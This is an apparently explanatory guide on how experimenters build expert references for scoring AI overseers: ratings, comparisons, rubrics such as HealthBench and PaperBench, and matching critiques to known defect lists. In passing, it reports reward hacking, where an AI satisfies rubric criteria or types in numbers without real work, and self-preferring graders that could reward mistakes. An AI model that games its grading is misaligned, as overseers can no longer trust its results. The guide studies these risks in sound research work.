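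None of these judges was human, and experts may be harder to sway, but GDPval's experts did respond to presentation. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for layout and formatting faults, raised its win rate by five points. Layout is part of the job in a slide deck, but an experimenter may not want it to count in a safety analysis. The experts may also have recognised some models by their style. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

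### What ratings leave out

Ratings record how good an output is, but they depend on each expert's own sense of the scale. One expert's 6 may be another's 4, and an expert who becomes harsher in the afternoon will give lower ratings throughout that session. Comparisons are less affected, because the same person reads both outputs in the same sitting.

Written descriptions of a rating scale may not be enough to fix what its scores mean. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) gave language-model judges a five-point scale with every point defined, from a clear falsehood to a fully truthful answer. Four open-weight judges rated answers from three question sets, each answer already known to be right or wrong. They gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When they could also see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than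 doubled, from 1.59 points to 3.30. On the study's main answers, which the judges rated without seeing the correct ones, their agreement was only 0.235 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The 3.30-point gap is probably close to the largest that a reference answer can produce. The right answers in this check were the benchmark's own, so a judge with the key mainly had to notice when an answer matched it. A grader scoring a partly correct report would still have to decide how much each departure from the reference matters.

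Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, ran into this problem with long reports while training a research agent. In their first design, a language model marked each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, without another report for comparison. About half the scores were near 1, the top of the scale, so they hardly separated good reports from poor ones. Xie and colleagues suspected the judge was generous because it had no reference.

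They then had a stronger model write a report for each task, and asked the judge only whether the agent's report won, tied or lost against it. The agent's report lost nearly every time, so almost all the scores were 0. A reference that is far better than everything compared with it is no more useful than having no reference. Their final design changed the scale as well as adding a reference, so their experience doesn't show what effect the reference had on its own.

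Both studies used language models as judges, so the size of the effect for human experts is unknown, but an experimenter can easily take the precaution of showing expert graders a few outputs with agreed grades before they start and repeating those outputs later to detect drift. Expert graders can also have a reference answer, provided they know that other good answers exist. The overseer shouldn't see it, since it would reveal what the experiment is testing.

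### Both methods on the same outputs

Bansal and colleagues also collected direct comparisons for 500 pairs of the answers their workers had rated. They then turned the ratings into preferences by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. These preferences matched the direct comparisons on only 40.6% of pairs.

Most of that disagreement comes from ties. The methods picked opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs, while on another 45% one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Different people also did the rating and the comparing, with 13 workers in each group, so some disagreement was inevitable. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among the people who made comparisons, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found that a fourth worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. The same rule gives 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Switching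 methods therefore seems to have reduced agreement little more than switching workers did, although this is a lenient comparison, because a single worker's choices are noisier than the pooled judgements behind the 63%.

GPT-3.5's ratings and pairwise comparisons matched on only 42% of about 42,000 pairs and gave opposite winners on 9%. In the model's case, a change of annotator can't explain this disagreement, because GPT-3.5 supplied both the ratings and the comparisons.

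The choice between ratings and comparisons can also affect which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often the picks beat answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained model's picks raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model's picks raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. An overseer trained on comparisons may likewise look better against a reference made of comparisons.

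### An automated grader for comparisons

Because expert comparisons are so slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. They coded each judgement as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is an expert's judgement and *A* the automated grader's, then

agreement = average of (1 − |*H* − *A*|)

Replacing the automated grader's judgement, *A*, with a second expert's judgement gives the rate at which experts agree with each other. The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

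A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the five-point gap may understate how much the grader could improve. Suppose there are no ties and experts split 82 to 18 on every pair. Two experts chosen at random will agree about 70% of the time, but a grader that always picks the majority's choice will agree with an expert 82% of the time. The best possible grader for GDPval might therefore score well above 70.8%.

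Agreement also depends on how often experts prefer the same side, just as the accuracy of the judge that called every solution correct depended on how many were correct. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a judge that always chose the professional would agree with them 87.5% of the time, ignoring ties. This helps explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weaker models.

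They found lower agreement on work from capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. In an oversight experiment, this would be a serious problem if the grader and the AI being overseen came from the same model family, because the grader might reward mistakes that the overseer was supposed to catch.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

An expert can also rate each of two outputs shown side by side. The experimenter converts the ratings into preferences but keeps the numbers, so a pair rated 6 and 5 remains distinct from a pair rated 2 and 1. OpenAI used this kind of rating to evaluate CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. But these ratings aren't interchangeable with ratings collected one output at a time. When Bansal and colleagues tried side-by-side rating on 500 pairs, the resulting preferences differed from those based on separate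 ratings 58% of the time.

Xie and colleagues' final design works in a similar way. The judge sees the agent's report and the reference report together and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted sum gives each report a total between 0 and 1, and the final score is the agent's total divided by the sum of the two totals. A final score above 0.5 means the agent's report beat the reference. But the division again discards the absolute level of quality. If the agent's total is 0.6 and the reference's is 0.8, the final score is 0.43, the same as for totals of 0.3 and 0.4. An experimenter who needs to know whether the report was any good should therefore keep the totals.

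Another option is to include an output that experts have already judged to be just good enough. If Y is that output in the pendulum example, Z probably falls short because its strength is lower. The strengths of 4, 2 and 1 then give some information about acceptability as well as order.

The right reference depends on what the overseer has to decide. If the overseer chooses between drafts or supplies preferences for training, expert comparisons fit because the experts make the same kind of judgment. If the overseer decides whether a report can go out, anchored ratings are the better choice because the reference has to show how good the report is on an absolute scale. Overseer A from the earlier example, which scored every answer one point too high, would look perfect if checked only against comparisons, because a constant error doesn't change the ranking.

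When there are many outputs, the choice between ratings and comparisons may depend on the experts' workload. Each expert needs to give only ten ratings for ten outputs, but ten outputs form 45 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate scores from fewer pairs if a chain of comparisons links all the outputs, though the estimates become less certain.

Experts can compare the finished work of two teams on the same task and also say whether each version is fit for use. They should check the important claims before choosing a winner, because one oversight protocol may just have led the AI to write more confidently.

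## Breaking quality into rubric items

An expert who gives a long report a single rating has to weigh its accuracy, coverage and usefulness at once. Someone who disagrees with the rating can't tell where the report lost points. Marking each rubric criterion separately shows this.

### From criteria to a score

The expert first writes criteria, each specific enough for another expert to mark as met or not met. Each criterion carries points, positive for something the output should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The grader adds up the points for every criterion the output meets and divides by the most that any output could earn:

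score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

The table applies a small rubric to two answers to the pendulum question. The familiar worked answer has a sound derivation but the wrong constant. The short answer gives the right formula and its limits without deriving it, and falsely claims that a heavier bob swings faster.

| Criterion | Points | Worked answer | Short answer |
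|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation of motion | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Solves it step by step | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the period as 2π√(*L*/*g*) | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Limits the formula to small swings | +1 | Not met | Met |
| Claims that the period depends on the bob's mass | −2 | Not met | Met |
| Total | | 4 | 4 |
| Score | | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two answers get equal scores although their marks differ on every line. A clockmaker could use the formula in the short answer, while a student would learn more mechanics from the worked one. The tie depends on the weights. If the correct formula earned 8 points instead of 5, the worked answer would score 0.31 and the short one 0.54. Experts therefore have to justify the weights as well as the marks, especially for critical faults.

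Dividing each score by the maximum possible score lets an experimenter average scores across rubrics of different lengths, but it makes each criterion count for more in a short rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applies physicians' criteria to the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Each summary had between 2 and 48 criteria, with a median of 12. If all the criteria were worth the same positive number of points, one mistaken mark would change the score by 50 percentage points in the shortest rubric and by about 2 in the longest.

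### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the language model GPT-4.1 marks the answers.

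To check GPT-4.1's marks, OpenAI had physicians mark model responses on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the results, which include 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one criterion, and 94% of cases were marked by exactly two physicians. GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked everything as met would score about 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), another medical benchmark, also uses macro-F1 to measure agreement.

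The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. If every case had exactly two physicians, these figures would imply a macro-F1 of about 0.68 for one physician scored against the other. GPT-4.1, at 0.709, therefore seems to do about as well as a second physician. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this disagreement caps the achievable score and largely explains GPT-4.1's result. But a grader that matched every unanimous verdict and marked all disputed criteria as not met would reach about 0.86, so there is room for improvement.

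*Does the Citation Matter?* later repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, which confirmed the earlier figure. But of the 41,180 criteria that GPT-4.1 went on to mark in that study, 85% applied to only one conversation. The physicians' check covered only the 34 shared criteria, so it isn't direct evidence of how well GPT-4.1 marks the others.

OpenAI had attributed the disagreement to many causes, including unclear criteria and differences in physicians' specialties and tolerance for risk. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on inconsistency in a physician's own marking. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two.

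They also found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Giving graders more context may therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### PaperBench and its tree of requirements

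*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used much longer rubrics to grade AI agents that try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, between 69 and 1,963 per paper. Two engineers drafted each rubric, and an author of the paper being replicated checked it. They kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Each rubric took many tens of hours to write.

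The items form a tree. Each item scores 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the items or smaller branches below it. For example, if the branch for implementing a paper's method carries 60% of the total weight, and one item carries a quarter of the weight within that branch, the item is worth 15% of the final score.

Starace and colleagues tested their automated grader on partial replications of five papers, which people had already marked item by item. The language model o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 for $66 per paper. A larger model, o1, reached 0.84 for $830, and random marking got 0.49. They treated the human marks as ideal performance and didn't compare two human graders, so 0.83 could be close to expert level or well short of it. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 on HealthBench is lower, but HealthBench includes evidence of how well physicians do the same grading.

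### RAND's test of simpler grading

Starace and colleagues expected that more reliable graders would need less finely divided rubrics. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested whether dividing the work helps at all. Their study for RAND, a research organisation, used four sets of work that people had already scored:

- **Essays:** 235 school essays, which two or three expert graders each had scored from 1 to 6.
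- **Biology answers:** 48 answers by a language model, which three biologists with doctorates had marked against lists of 1 to 22 items.
- **DNA tasks:** records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences through a company's software interface. One of three biologists with doctorates had scored each record from 0 to 6.
- **Harmful requests:** 596 responses from language models. Three people had judged whether each response complied, giving a score from 0 to 3.

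Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a language model as a grader. The first and simplest gave the model the whole rubric in one request. The second had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first. The third, used for the two biology sets, graded each listed item in a separate request and added up the marks. For the fourth, used for the essays and harmful requests, they had a model divide the general rubric into weighted criteria, and they tuned the weights on 85 artificial examples. The fifth used software called DSPy to tune the instructions automatically.

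They measured the average absolute difference between the grader's score and the expert score, normalised so that results on different scales were comparable. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the errors were:

| Work | Whole rubric | Separate items or criteria | Rewritten rubric | Tuned instructions | Baseline grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.286 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 | – |
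| DNA tasks | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 | 0.129 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 | 0.346 |

Whole-rubric grading reduced the baseline graders' error by 9 to 25 percentage points, which is the headline result. The baselines were weak. The DNA tasks used a small version of GPT-4.1, and the essays and harmful requests used Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. The error itself ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 across the five models tested. If it was normalised by dividing by the width of the scale, GPT-4.1 was off by about two-thirds of a point on the essays.

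Splitting the rubric never helped GPT-4.1, but it reduced the three smaller models' error on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Some of the elaborate methods may also have failed for uninteresting reasons. With the tuned instructions, four models had the same error of 0.188 on the DNA tasks, which suggests they may all have given nearly every record the same score.

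These results are not evidence against expert-written criteria. In the biology set, the whole-rubric method still used the biologists' list, but put all of it in one request. The criteria that did badly on the harmful requests were written by a model, and their weights were tuned on artificial data. The study also left out reasoning models, so its advice may not apply to newer graders.

Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with human non-experts, who would be the unaided overseers in an oversight experiment. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 different essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology each graded all 48 biology answers. In the most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the human graders' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. Only the essay result was statistically significant, and both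 differences were smaller than the study could reliably detect. One person's batch of essays cost $300 to grade, compared with 19 cents for GPT-4.1.

### Scoring each part by a written rule

In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents fill in tables rather than write reports that would each get one overall mark. Each of the 100 research tasks has eight questions about each of eight companies or other entities, making 64 cells. The agent searches the web for the answers. Each cell earns 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, and the task score is the average.

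The scoring rule depends on the type of reference answer. For most precise figures, an answer within 10% earns full marks, and one that is further off but in the right direction earns 0.5. If nobody has published the figure, the agent earns 1 for saying so and explaining why, 0.5 for a wide range with a stated method, and 0 for any precise number.

One cell was meant to contain the profit margin on a Qualcomm AI chip, which Qualcomm doesn't disclose. Claude Opus 4.7 said the figure was unavailable and scored 1. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range and scored 0.5, while Qwen 3.6 Plus took a precise number from an anonymous blog and scored 0. Pass/fail grading would have given at least two of these responses the same score.

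Marking the cells separately also made it possible to classify the failures. In a sample of 500 failed cells, unsupported precision accounted for 38% of the weaker models' failures and 22% of the four strongest models' failures. The strongest models more often found the right figures but combined them incorrectly.

Written rules also make the experts' own mistakes easier to find. GPT-5.5 got half marks for BYD's gross profit per vehicle because it applied the profit margin to total revenue instead of the car division's revenue. Xie, Shi and colleagues say this put its answer 34% below the reference of 38,200 yuan. But with the figures they give, the calculation they treat as correct is 602 billion × 20.2% / 4.27 million, or about 28,500 yuan, which is 25% below the reference. GPT-5.5's method gives about 36,800 yuan, well within the tolerance. The reference or one of the inputs must be wrong,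 and readers could not have discovered this from a bare mark of 6 out of 10.

The rules still leave some room for judgement. For example, a "marginally relevant attempt" earns 0.25, but the default rules don't define that phrase. GPT-5.5 graded the answers and agreed well with two human annotators on 200 cells (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But it also graded its own answers, which scored highest at 33.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7's at 31.8%. A slight bias toward its own answers could account for that lead.

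### Marking the overseer item by item

To score an overseer this way, an experimenter has the overseer and the expert mark the same outputs on the same criteria. Comparing only their totals can be misleading. An overseer who gave the short pendulum answer the worked answer's marks would match the expert's score of 0.40 but be wrong about all five criteria.

Suppose an overseer marks 20 pendulum answers with the same rubric:

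| Criterion | Marks that match the expert's |
|---|---|
| Equation of motion | 19 of 20 |
| Step-by-step solution | 18 of 20 |
| Correct formula | 11 of 20 |
| Small swings | 18 of 20 |
| Claim about mass | 14 of 20 |
| All criteria | 80 of 100 |

Overall agreement is 80%, but the overseer does little better than chance on the formula, which carries the most points. This overseer would probably benefit more from help checking constants than from help following derivations.

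The experimenter also needs to know how well experts would do. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test of an automated grader whose design would also suit overseers. Three senior physicians who hadn't written the rubrics marked the same criteria independently. The study compared each physician's marks with a reference made from the other two physicians' marks, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too generous for a small experiment, because the interval widens as the sample shrinks. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the macro-F1 between two physicians on 50 cases.

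A criterion can reveal the answer. An overseer who reads "gives the period as 2π√(*L*/*g*)" only has to compare two formulas. Changing the criterion to "gives the correct period" tests whether the overseer knows or can work out which formula is right. Even then, the overseer knows to check the period, so their score will probably overstate how well they would do without a rubric.

The 100 marks in the example are also not independent pieces of evidence, because an overseer who can't follow an answer is likely to misjudge several criteria at once. PaperBench has an extreme case of items that fail together. A submission without the script that runs its code fails every item about running the code or matching the results, which for one paper is 1,837 of the 1,963 items.

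Treating the marks as independent gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. A common correction divides the number of marks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of criteria per output and *ρ* is the correlation between being right on one criterion and being right on another in the same output. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 100 marks give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 6.9 points. Marking more outputs usually reduces the error more than adding criteria to the same outputs. A full analysis would model the clustering directly.

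### Objections to rubrics

If experts can't agree on the individual marks, breaking a judgement into parts may only make it look more precise. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, and better wording would probably not have fixed this, since differences between criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Experts also disagree when they give overall ratings, but a rubric shows which criteria they disagree on, so the experimenter can report the overseer's results separately for disputed and undisputed criteria. Dropping the disputed criteria would make the test easier, because they probably include many of the hardest judgements.

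Experts also can't anticipate every valid method or every mistake. Someone could derive the pendulum's period from conservation of energy, without the equation of motion, and lose two points even though the method is valid. An answer could contain a dangerous mistake that no criterion covers. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their rubrics would have been equally valid. Experts can reduce the problem by reading some outputs before they finish the rubric and by adding a criterion for any other serious error. They can also give each output an overall rating, then look closely at those where the rating and the rubric score differ. Even with these steps, an overseer gets no credit for noticing a real flaw that the experts missed.

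An AI may also learn to satisfy the criteria without doing good work, particularly if developers use the rubric score as a reward in training. Criteria that check appearances are the easiest to exploit. o1 scored 43.4% on a version of PaperBench that asked only for code and graded only whether it looked correct, but 24.4% on the full benchmark, where the code also had to run and reproduce the paper's results. Starace and colleagues hid the rubric from the agents and ran each submission on a fresh machine to tell reproduced results from numbers an agent had typed in, but they still could not rule out loopholes.

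## Matching an overseer's criticisms to a list of known defects

A rubric lists what the overseer should check, but someone reviewing a real report has to notice problems unprompted. To test this ability, an experimenter can ask the overseer for an open-ended critique and compare it with a defect list that the overseer hasn't seen.

Experts first draw up the reference defect list. Someone then splits the critique into separate claims, and a matcher, either a person or a language model, decides which claims describe which defects. The experimenter calculates:

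precision = claims that match a defect / all claims

recall = defects that at least one claim matches / all listed defects

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

False alarms lower precision, and missed defects lower recall. F1 combines precision and recall and lies closer to the lower one. This F1 works like the one for pass-or-fail verdicts, but counts claims and defects instead of whole outputs. Accuracy has no equivalent here because nobody can count the problems an overseer rightly didn't raise.

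### A worked example

Suppose an AI writes a report on building a pendulum clock, and experts list five defects in it. The overseer makes eight criticisms of the report, and the experts later check the ones that don't match any defect on the list.

| Overseer's claim | Listed defect | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| The period formula lacks a factor of 2 | Wrong constant | – |
| The formula holds only for small swings | Missing caveat | – |
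| The value of *g* should be 9.81, not 9.18 | Wrong value of *g* | – |
| The rod will lengthen in warm weather, which the report ignores | None | Real |
| A graph has no units | None | Real |
| The equation of motion has the wrong sign | None | False |
| The derivation should use conservation of energy | None | Not a defect |
| The brass bob will rust | None | False |

The overseer missed two listed defects: the report's claims that a heavier bob swings faster and that shortening the pendulum slows the clock. Precision is 3/8, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.46. Once the experts add the two real problems to the list, precision rises to 5/8, recall to 5/7 and F1 to 0.67, although the critique hasn't changed.

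The new recall is biased upward, because the overseer has by definition found both of the added defects. The problem is clearer if a second overseer reviews the same report and makes four claims. Three match the original list, and the fourth is a real defect that nobody else noticed. A fair comparison scores both overseers against one list of everyone's confirmed discoveries, which now has eight defects.

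| | Precision, recall and F1 on the original list | Precision, recall and F1 on the pooled list |
|---|---|---|
| First overseer | 3/8, 3/5, 0.46 | 5/8, 5/8, 0.63 |
| Second overseer | 3/4, 3/5, 0.67 | 4/4, 4/8, 0.67 |

The second overseer's lead in F1 shrinks from 0.21 to 0.04. An experimenter who used only the original list would have concluded that the first overseer was much worse.

When an overseer reviews many outputs, its overall F1 also depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 on one output, and the reverse on another. Its F1 is 0.33 on each, so its average F1 is 0.33. Averaging precision and recall first gives 0.6 for both, and therefore an F1 of 0.6. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) averages the F1 scores of separate reviews and warns that the result isn't the F1 of the average precision and recall.

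### Planted and natural defects

Experimenters can plant defects in good work or collect work whose defects someone has already found. Planting gives them a precise record of what is wrong. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a language model planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and recorded the location, original text, altered text and correct answer for each.

Good planted errors are hard to make. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but AI reviewers found the first set too easily. Litvak then deleted information as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. On the final set, the best of 11 systems caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

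Natural defects are more realistic but need more filtering. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of critical errors. A language model selected 2,190 whose withdrawal notices clearly specified the error. The researchers then removed unsuitable cases by hand, including errors that a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the underlying code. Counting those as misses would be unfair. A natural list contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it probably underrepresents the subtlest ones.

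Either kind of test should include some outputs that experts believe are sound. Recall is undefined for these because they have no known defects, but counting the false claims shows whether the overseer criticizes every output.

### Claims that match nothing on the list

Reference lists are often far from complete. Code review benchmarks, for example, commonly use the comments that engineers left on a pull request (a proposed change to a program). *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used AI tools to find further problems and experts to verify them, which increased the number of known issues by 285%. The original comments covered only about 26% of the final list, so an overseer who raised every issue on that list and nothing else would have had a precision of about 26% against the original comments.

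Litvak doesn't report precision, because the papers had flaws of their own that nobody had listed. The figures below, which assume that each caught error corresponds to one finding, show how misleading precision would be.

| System | Errors caught | Findings | Share matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23% | 0.32 |
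| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24% | 0.27 |

The system that caught the fewest errors would score higher on F1 than the one that caught the most. GPT-5.5 may have raised hundreds of false alarms or found hundreds of real flaws, and we can't determine which from these numbers.

Papers differ in how they score claims that match no known defect. *When Does a Second Model Help?* counts them all as false, even those that describe a real defect that existed before the known ones were planted. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) leaves out precision because counting unmatched claims as false would make it misleading. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) scores whether a reviewer finds the one known defect in each case and counts other correct reports separately as valid suggestions.

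Reporting only recall is also a problem, because an overseer can raise recall by making more criticisms. When *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared model judges with human experts, higher recall seemed to come mainly from assigning more error labels. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models flagged most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors". A manual check of some of these claims found a mix of false, plausible and trivial ones (such as a missing decimal point).

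The best solution is to have experts judge the unmatched claims, as in the worked example. If there are too many to check, experts can judge a random sample. GPT-5.5 had about 441 unmatched findings in Litvak's test. If experts checked 50 of them and found that 30 were real, its estimated precision would rise from 14% to about 66%. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) includes a similar check of 150 comments by automated code reviewers, 91 of which identified real issues.

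Experts don't always agree on whether a reported defect is real. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) asked experts about 24 apparent mismatches between programs and their documentation. Majorities called 15 genuine and seven false, and the votes on the other two were tied. Precision is therefore 63% if the ties count as false and 71% if they count as genuine.

An outdated reference can also make a correct claim look wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes two AI reviewers that called Java 25 the latest version with long-term support, although a human reviewer had confirmed Java 21. The study treats Java 25 as made up, but Oracle released it as a long-term support version in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have been right by the time they ran.

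Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural defects remain. If an overseer catches 60% of the planted errors and finds 12 confirmed natural ones, there may be about 20 natural ones in total. This assumes both kinds are equally easy to find. Litvak suggests a similar correction for each type of error, but notes that it fails for types no system catches.

### What counts as a match

The way the experimenter splits a critique into claims can change precision. Suppose the first overseer had mentioned the missing factor of 2 three times, making ten claims in total. If every mention counts as a match, precision is 5/10. If the repeats count as false, it is 3/10, and if the experimenter merges the three mentions before scoring, it stays at 3/8. Merging is usually the fairest choice, since repetition wastes the reader's time but isn't a false alarm.

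*When Does a Second Model Help?* credits each defect at most once, in the order the reviewer lists its claims. Order can matter when a claim is vague. Suppose the known defects include a wrong constant and a missing caveat. Claim A could match either one, but claim B could match only the constant. If A comes first and is matched to the constant, B has nothing left to match. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses bipartite matching, which considers all possible pairs together. Here it would assign A to the caveat and B to the constant, for two matches instead of one. One-to-one matching can still be too strict when a single claim correctly describes two defects.

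Partial matches also need a rule. "There is something wrong with the formula" points towards the missing factor of 2, but wouldn't help anyone fix it. If one of the first overseer's three matches were this vague, recall on the original list would be 2/5 under a strict rule, 3/5 under a lenient one and 1/2 with half credit. The human evaluators in *LAURA* (2025), a study of automated code review, sorted reviews into four categories: full match, partial match, no overlap with the reference, and contradiction of the reference. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.804.

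Strict and lenient matchers can give different results for the same critiques. The SPOT benchmark of errors in scientific papers originally used a matcher that required exact keywords from the reference. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) replaced it with one that checks whether the criticism is logically equivalent to the reference. Under the new rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 equation and proof errors in 26 papers, a figure that isn't comparable with scores from the keyword matcher.

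An overseer can also point to the right place for the wrong reason. In one example from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, an instruction file referred to a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer flagged this, while an AI reviewer praised the folder structure as correct. A matcher that only compared locations would have counted the praise as a catch. The matcher should check that the overseer calls the passage wrong and gives the right reason. For an omission, which has no exact location, the matcher can compare only the reason.

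### How reliable model matchers are

Most large experiments use a language model to do the matching, since people can't read thousands of claims. The model's agreement with human matchers varies considerably between studies.

In *SWR-Bench* (2025), three experts and three model judges decided whether code reviews had found known defects. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across all pairs, including pairs of humans. *CodeReviewBench* reports a kappa of 0.71, with human and automated matching agreeing on 95 of 111 cases. The 111 cases exclude 14 others on which the human was uncertain. Counting those 14 as disagreements would lower agreement from 86% to 76%. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025) found a kappa of only 0.53 between a model judge and humans. Kumar reports 0.75 for the main judge and 0.62 in a check with a second judge, so the choice of model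 may also matter.

Matching seems more reliable than asking a model how good a critique is. When *SWR-Bench* used each method to choose the better of two reviews, judges that counted matches agreed with human preferences at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.62, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 for judges that gave overall scores. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) chose a similar matcher after testing several automatic measures against the judgements of four senior developers. Measures based on shared wording agreed with the developers much less than the matcher did.

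Matcher errors usually make overseers look more alike than they are. Suppose a matcher credits an overseer with 90% of the defects it catches, but also with 10% of the defects it misses. An overseer that finds 80% of the defects will score 74%, and one that finds 40% will score 42%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32.

Long critiques also give the matcher more chances to make a mistake. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly linking any given claim to a particular defect, an overseer who missed that defect will get undeserved credit 15% of the time with eight claims, and 64% of the time with 50. This calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, which they may not be. Still, the risk of undeserved credit is a reason to report the number of claims next to recall, and to check the matcher separately on long critiques.

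A small check can't establish that a matcher is nearly perfect. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a check in which a second judge reviewed 40 automated verdicts on whether review findings were real and disagreed with none of them. The true disagreement rate could still be about 7%. Both judges were language models, so they could have made the same mistakes.

### FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets for testing whether overseers find the actual error in flawed work.

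| Dataset | Work to be judged | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Step-by-step solutions to 95 problems, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted them, and the researchers checked and revised them |
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes, described by clinicians |
| CELS | 452 arguments by language models about law, surgery and Lojban | The models' own mistakes, marked sentence by sentence by experts |
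| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to 191 very difficult science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Python650 | Programs for 648 competition problems, with arguments for and against each | GPT-4 inserted bugs in half the programs, and programmers described flaws in the arguments |

These references took a lot of work. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and Recchia and colleagues used only the 222 questions on which at least one of two clinicians agreed with the official answer. In CELS, a sentence counted as flawed only if at least two experts had found a problem with it, and Recchia and colleagues left out sentences that only one expert had criticised. Excluding those sentences makes the reference more reliable but probably removes some of the hardest cases.

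The match task is to decide whether a solution or sentence is correct or flawed. The error-grading task is to decide whether the explanation of a flaw agrees with an expert's. For error grading, a language model quotes the errors from both explanations, compares them and answers "equivalent" or "different". Recchia and colleagues call this grading model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the version identifier they give belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the models under test. They acknowledge that the grading model may favour certain styles of explanation.

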